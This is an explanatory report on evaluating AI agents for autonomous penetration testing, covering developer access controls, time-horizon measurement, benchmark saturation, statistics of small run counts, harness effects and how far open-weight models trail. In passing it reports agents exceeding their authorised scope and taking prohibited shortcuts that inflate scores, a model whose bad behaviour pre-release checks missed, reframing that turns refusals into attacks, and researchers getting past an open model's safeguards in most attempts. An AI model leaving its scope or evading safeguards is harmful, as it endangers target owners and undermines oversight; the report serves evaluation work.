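A team leader already answers for colleagues without seeing every command they run. This is reasonable because the leader knows their records and can expect them to behave next month much as they did last month. But an agent's behaviour may change when its developer updates the model. This would also make it hard for an insurer to set a price, and the available violation rates come from puzzles and staged incidents, not from work for clients.

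### Who may use the strongest models

A testing company also needs permission from a model's developer to use the model for hacking. Safeguards on public models block or limit such work, and they can't reliably distinguish testers from criminals because both make the same requests. Developers therefore vet customers. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI still monitors users after approving them for the more permissive GPT-6.2 Astra.

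Anthropic's restrictions on high-risk security work interrupted some of the early trials by Lovelace and colleagues until the team gained approval through the company's Cyber Verification Program. The researchers reasonably did not count those runs as failures by the agent. A client would be less forgiving if a test stopped halfway, and a testing company that lost its approval might have to abandon its work or finish it with a weaker model.

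Approval means that a developer trusts the customer, but the owner of a particular target may not have agreed to a test, and an approved tester can still enter the wrong address.

These controls also apply only to models that their developers host. Lovelace and colleagues ran Kimi K2.5, which got about halfway on the machines it couldn't finish, on ordinary university computers with no provider restrictions. For now, the controls limit what a tester without approval can do but don't stop a criminal from using an open model.

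### Permanent limits and present choices

Penetration testing will always need authorisation, because breaking in without the owner's consent isn't a penetration test. This doesn't prevent autonomy, since the owner consents before the agent starts. The need for a person or company to answer for the result is nearly as permanent, but it doesn't rule out an unattended agent either. Owners of dangerous machinery are responsible for what it does without approving each movement. They accept that responsibility when they know how often the machine fails and can limit the damage, and neither condition is yet met for agents on live networks.

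The rules about testers' qualifications can change. The NCSC reviews the CHECK standard every year, and in November 2024 it changed which qualifications count. DORA already lets a financial firm hire testers who don't meet every requirement, in exceptional circumstances and with extra precautions. That exception is meant for firms that can't find qualified people, so an agent's lower price would be a poor argument for using it. Regulators could write different rules for agents, but they would need another way to judge whether a tester can be trusted near other people's systems, which is mostly what they now use clearances, references and years of experience for.

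Access to the strongest models could change fastest, because a developer can tighten or relax its access rules without waiting for new laws. Its decision may depend as much on fear of misuse by others as on what legitimate testers have done.

Agents' tendency to exceed their limits is a technical problem rather than a legal one, and the improvement from Mythos 5 to its successors suggests that training can reduce it. Anthropic found that more alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, reduced the biased reasoning seen in its incidents. But it could not identify a single cause of that reasoning, and its pre-release checks had not shown that Mythos 5 would behave so badly.

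## Reading test results as evidence that the limits are easing

Tests of hacking ability can be misleading, as were the Anthropic checks that failed to predict how one of its models would behave. A score may rise because the model has improved, or because it had more tokens, a better harness or a network that happened to suit it. The best models already score so high on some tests that their scores can hardly rise.

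### How a time horizon is computed

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a chosen success rate, where length is the time a human expert needs. Evaluators collect tasks of many lengths, run the model on each, and fit a curve of success rate against task length. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses the chosen rate.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* follows METR's method, which uses a logistic curve that gives the chance of success on a task of length t as 1/(1+(t/h)^b). Here h is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of only one hour, so a horizon means little without its success rate.

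AISI computes 80% horizons on self-contained hacking tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per task. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

AISI then fits an exponential curve to the best models' horizons over time. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months, or slightly less than threefold growth per year. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth per year. The second estimate covers a different period, starting with the first reasoning models in late 2024, so the change doesn't show that progress suddenly sped up between November and February. The 4.7-month estimate is fairly robust, since leaving out any one model moves it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results on software tasks imply 4.2 months over a similar period.

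Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes about five doublings, or nearly two years at 4.7 months each. But less than a year after Sonnet 4.5 came out, Mythos Preview was solving eight-hour tasks on every attempt. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the jump, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacking model at the time.

### When the best models solve nearly everything

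Evaluators can calculate a horizon only if the model fails some of the tasks. Otherwise the results don't show the task length at which its success rate starts to fall, and the true horizon could be 12 hours or 12 weeks. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and solved the sixth after AISI removed the token limit.

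Without the token limit, success rates are too high for AISI to compute time horizons. But the limit makes the result depend partly on how efficiently a model uses tokens, not just on how long a task it can sustain.

Scores on other tests were nearing the maximum at the same time. A June 2026 newsletter by Doroshenko listed GPT-5.5 at 93% on CVE-Bench, a set of 40 publicly catalogued web weaknesses, and at 96% on OpenAI's professional-level security puzzles. The puzzle score counts a puzzle as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. If all the puzzles were equally hard, a model that solved each one in only 24% of attempts would reach 96%, so a near-maximum score doesn't always mean the model is reliable. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported in July that companies were already redesigning how they measure hacking ability.

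Models can quickly use up the room left for improvement on a benchmark, as results on ExploitBench show. This public benchmark asks models to build working exploits for 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. In July 2026, the joint British and American *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reported that the best models achieved the most serious outcome, running the attacker's own code, on an average of 20 flaws. In September, GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

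Models reached the maximum score on Zero Energy, the AISI range with no planted route, the first time AISI used it. One model never solved it and the next two always did, so the result shows that those two passed a threshold but not by how much.

Evaluators can avoid saturation by putting many tests on one scale. UK AISI and CAISI use an approach based on item response theory, in which a model's chance of success depends on the difference between its ability and the task's difficulty. On their scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model with a 50% chance would rise to about 91%. Evaluators can then replace easy tasks with harder ones and still compare new models with old ones, as long as enough models have attempted both sets. Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks on its own scale and concluded that Mythos Preview was a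 major advance in building exploits. However, most of those benchmarks test that skill, so the combined score is weak evidence of how well a model can cross a network or find all of a client's weaknesses.

### What ten or twelve runs can support

GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. If its true success rate were 78%, the chance of 12 successes in a row would be about 5% (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05), so the true rate is above about 78% with 95% confidence. This is a one-sided lower bound. The two-sided intervals below allow for error in both directions, so their lower limits are slightly lower.

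| Result | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |
| Newer Mythos Preview checkpoint on The Last Ones, 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| April Mythos Preview checkpoint on The Last Ones, 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |

The intervals for the two Mythos Preview checkpoints overlap heavily. If both had a true success rate of about 45%, two sets of ten runs would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The six complete runs are therefore weak evidence that the newer checkpoint was better on this range, though it also completed a second range that the older one could not.

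Two models may differ in ability even if their intervals overlap. The best closed models tested by July completed The Last Ones in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The interval for 7 of 10 runs from 35% to 93%, which overlaps with Kimi K3's, but two equally able models would differ by six successes, as these two did, only about 1% of the time.

Some published results rest on even fewer runs. AISI gave several models that predate Mythos Preview five runs each at the full budget of 100 million tokens. No run finished, but a model that succeeds 45% of the time would still fail five times in a row about one time in twenty. These models completed so few steps that such a high success rate is very unlikely, which is a good reason to report how far each run got as well as whether it finished.

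Conde and colleagues recommend reporting both a significance test and the effect size when comparing agents. Suppose one agent finds an average of 45 weaknesses per run and another finds 50, each with a standard deviation of 5. The difference of one standard deviation is large. But with three runs each, the test they recommend gives a p-value of about 0.29, well short of the usual standard for significance. A reader who saw only the p-value might wrongly conclude that the agents were equally good.

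Establishing high reliability takes many runs. To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 95% of the time, an evaluator would need 59 successes without a failure. Showing a success rate of at least 99% would take 299. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, those tests would cost about $10,000 and $50,000, so the number of runs now depends partly on how much evaluators choose to spend.

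### Many runs on one network

These intervals describe further runs on the same network. Suppose an agent always gets into half of all company networks and never gets into the other half. An evaluator who picked one network at random and ran the agent on it 12 times would have a 50% chance of seeing 12 successes. More runs on that network would not reveal that the agent fails on half of all networks.

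One success on each of 12 randomly chosen networks would be much better evidence. The arithmetic is the same, but the 78% figure would apply to networks of that kind rather than to repeated attempts on one network. If only 24 runs are possible, two runs on each of 12 networks would generally be more informative than 24 runs on one.

Networks differ greatly in practice, as the uneven results across AgentCyberRange's eight networks showed. Even a dozen networks might not be enough if the same team built them all, because designers tend to repeat their habits.

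### Why a score can be too high or too low

Published solutions can inflate a test score. ExploitBench uses real flaws that researchers have already found, and a recent model's training data may include descriptions of them, so part of a perfect score could come from memorization. Private tests reduce this risk, but outsiders can't check them.

Prohibited shortcuts can also inflate a score, because a shortcut that works and goes unnoticed counts as a success. Internet access creates more opportunities for such shortcuts. OpenAI reports that a configuration mistake let models reach the internet in tests by Irregular that were supposed to be isolated. Evaluators therefore have to check how an agent achieved its score before trusting it.

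A test with a small token budget underestimates what a model can do. AISI compared seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 on its two early ranges and found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. When both models had 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Extra tokens can't explain that difference, so it is better evidence that the models themselves improved.

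Safeguards can distort a test result in either direction. Disabling them, as AISI did on Zero Energy, overstates what an ordinary user could achieve, while leaving them on can make a refusal look like a lack of skill. A testing company needs to know how the version it can obtain will perform, which may match neither result.

### Booz Allen's index and the effect of the harness

A weak harness can also hide much of a model's ability. AISI reports that in late 2024 the best harness raised average success on a set of software tasks by almost 40% over the best model with minimal support. The gap later narrowed, but AISI couldn't tell whether harnesses had become less important or the benchmark had become too easy. SANS, a security training organisation, reports that the internet company Cloudflare tested Mythos and judged the harness the most important part of using any model.

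*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from the American consulting firm Booz Allen, provides the most striking example in hacking. The firm tested 18 models, giving each an attacking machine but no special tools or harness. Half of a model's score measures how well it finds flaws in compiled software, and half measures how far it gets in attacking a Windows company network, with and without a stolen employee login. Booz Allen scored the attacks from network and security logs, which protects the results from models' false claims of success.

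| Model | Finding flaws | Attacking the network | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | 80 |
| Grok-4.5 | 43 | 55 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 53 | 46 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 20 | 56 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 27 | 13 |

Mythos took full control of the network in every attempt that began with a stolen login, and it was the only model to take control from outside the network without one. Sonnet 5 ranked 15th, but Claude Sonnet "rivaled" Mythos when Booz Allen gave it an attack harness.

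The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes this as closing a 67-point gap. That overstates the evidence, because Booz Allen published no score for Sonnet with the harness and did not say how many runs it made. If the harness helped only with attacking the network, the gap to close was 59 points.

Some of Sonnet's gain with the harness could have come from fewer refusals rather than better hacking. Booz Allen notes that a model may refuse an attack in one set-up and carry it out when it has specialist tools or a different framing. Either way, the figure of 13 was a poor measure of what someone could do with Sonnet 5.

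Booz Allen has a commercial interest in alarming results. It announced the index in the same press release as Vellox Labs Guile, a product it sells for defending against autonomous attacks (Booz Allen, 2026). Its figures are also inconsistent in places. It states that all nine frontier models in one group scored zero on a previously unseen flaw, but also that Mythos exploited that flaw. It describes near-perfect results on a planted flaw across all types of model, yet eight of the 18 models scored zero for finding flaws overall. The harness result is still plausible, since GPT-5 finished anywhere from seventh to last on the university network depending on its harness, but it needs a published score and a replication.

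An October update from Booz Allen (2026) covered 30 models, three of which could carry out the whole attack, up from one. Claude Opus 5 ranked first, gaining full control in every attempt from both starting positions. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused the attack tests because Booz Allen lacked special access, so their attack results don't measure their ability.

An evaluator should use the same harness for every model when measuring whether models are improving, but the best harness available when measuring what an agent can do for a client. AISI's time horizons use a simple harness, so they are better suited to tracking improvement and should not be read as the longest jobs an agent can do.

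### How far open-weight models trail

Once a model can do something, it matters how soon everyone else can use a model that does it too. That happens at the latest when an open-weight model can do it, because anyone can download and run such a model, and no developer can restrict or withdraw it after release.

AISI measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the closed model that an open one matches and comparing their release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on AISI's short tasks, a lag of four months. On the longer ranges, it matched Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of almost seven months. AISI's overall estimate was 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than tasks.

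Two other estimates are similar. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the later GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months before. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, find that both GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier, can build complete exploits on their own. They also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer and has an interest in presenting open models as dangerous.

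A lag measured in months can mean a large difference in ability when the best models are improving quickly. If horizons double every 4.7 months, a model four months behind can handle tasks a little over half as long as the best model can, and a model seven months behind can handle tasks a little over a third as long. If progress at the frontier sped up and the lag stayed the same, the difference in ability would grow.

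The difference may also be larger for long, unattended work. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the open model's remaining weakness less to gaps in basic knowledge than to unreliability over long operations and difficulty recovering from setbacks. Kimi K3's results on The Last Ones fit that description. UK AISI and CAISI found that it completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts but reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps.

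Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reports that it matched Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security. Mythos 5 was released in June. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, so the lag was four months to the model's release and five to the release of its weights. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

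OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model known to solve Zero Energy, in September 2026. If open-weight models continue to lag by four to seven months, one of similar ability would arrive between January and April 2027. This projection rests on only a few models, and a lag in reliability could delay that arrival. Such a model would help criminals, but authorised testers could also run it on a client's own machines.

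### What strong evidence would look like

A test with the six features below would be strong evidence that agents can work unattended on complex networks. Each feature has been attempted, at least partly, in published tests.

| Feature | Error it guards against | Closest published attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Several networks no model has seen | Mistaking success on one network for general ability | AgentCyberRange's eight networks, whose designs are now public |
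| Separate outside and inside starts | Counting access that the evaluator supplied as a break-in | Booz Allen's tests with and without a stolen login |
| Active defenders | Rewarding noisy attacks that a security team would stop | The 20 attacks on two defended ranges, all by one older model |
| Cloud services and users | Testing a simpler network than most clients have | AISI's search of its own cloud, on a copy without real users |
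| Scored scope violations | Treating a reckless success as a good one | AISI's study of shortcuts, on puzzles |
| A human team on the same target | Having no standard for a good result | The ten professionals on the university network, who worked alone |

Evaluators should report results separately for tests that start outside the network and tests that start inside it. Suppose an agent gets in from outside in 40% of attempts and, once inside, reaches its goal in 90%. It completes the whole attack only 36% of the time, but a test that started inside would show a 90% success rate. The higher figure is right for a client who wants an assumed-breach test, but a client worried about attackers from the internet should use the 36% figure.

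Active defenders and users should be present in the same test, because a defender on an empty network can treat every login as suspicious.

Measuring scope violations takes far more runs than measuring successes, because even a rare violation matters. Twelve runs without a violation are compatible with a true rate as high as about 22%. A client would want a much lower rate, and showing that fewer than 1% of runs contain a violation would take 299 runs without one. The evaluator also has to put tempting targets just outside the scope, or the absence of violations may only mean that the agent had no reason to leave the scope.

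If experienced human testers attempted a new range with the same scope and time limit as the autonomous system, their results would give evaluators a baseline for coverage, false reports and damage as well as speed. Their findings would also help evaluators build the list of real weaknesses needed to calculate recall.

No published test appears to include all six features, and results from separate tests are hard to combine because the tests usually used different agents. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, but the agents on the university network used models from 2025, and the attacker on the defended ranges was Claude Opus 4.6. Testing one current agent with the same harness in all of these settings would show where it still fails, and would be cheaper than building a new range.
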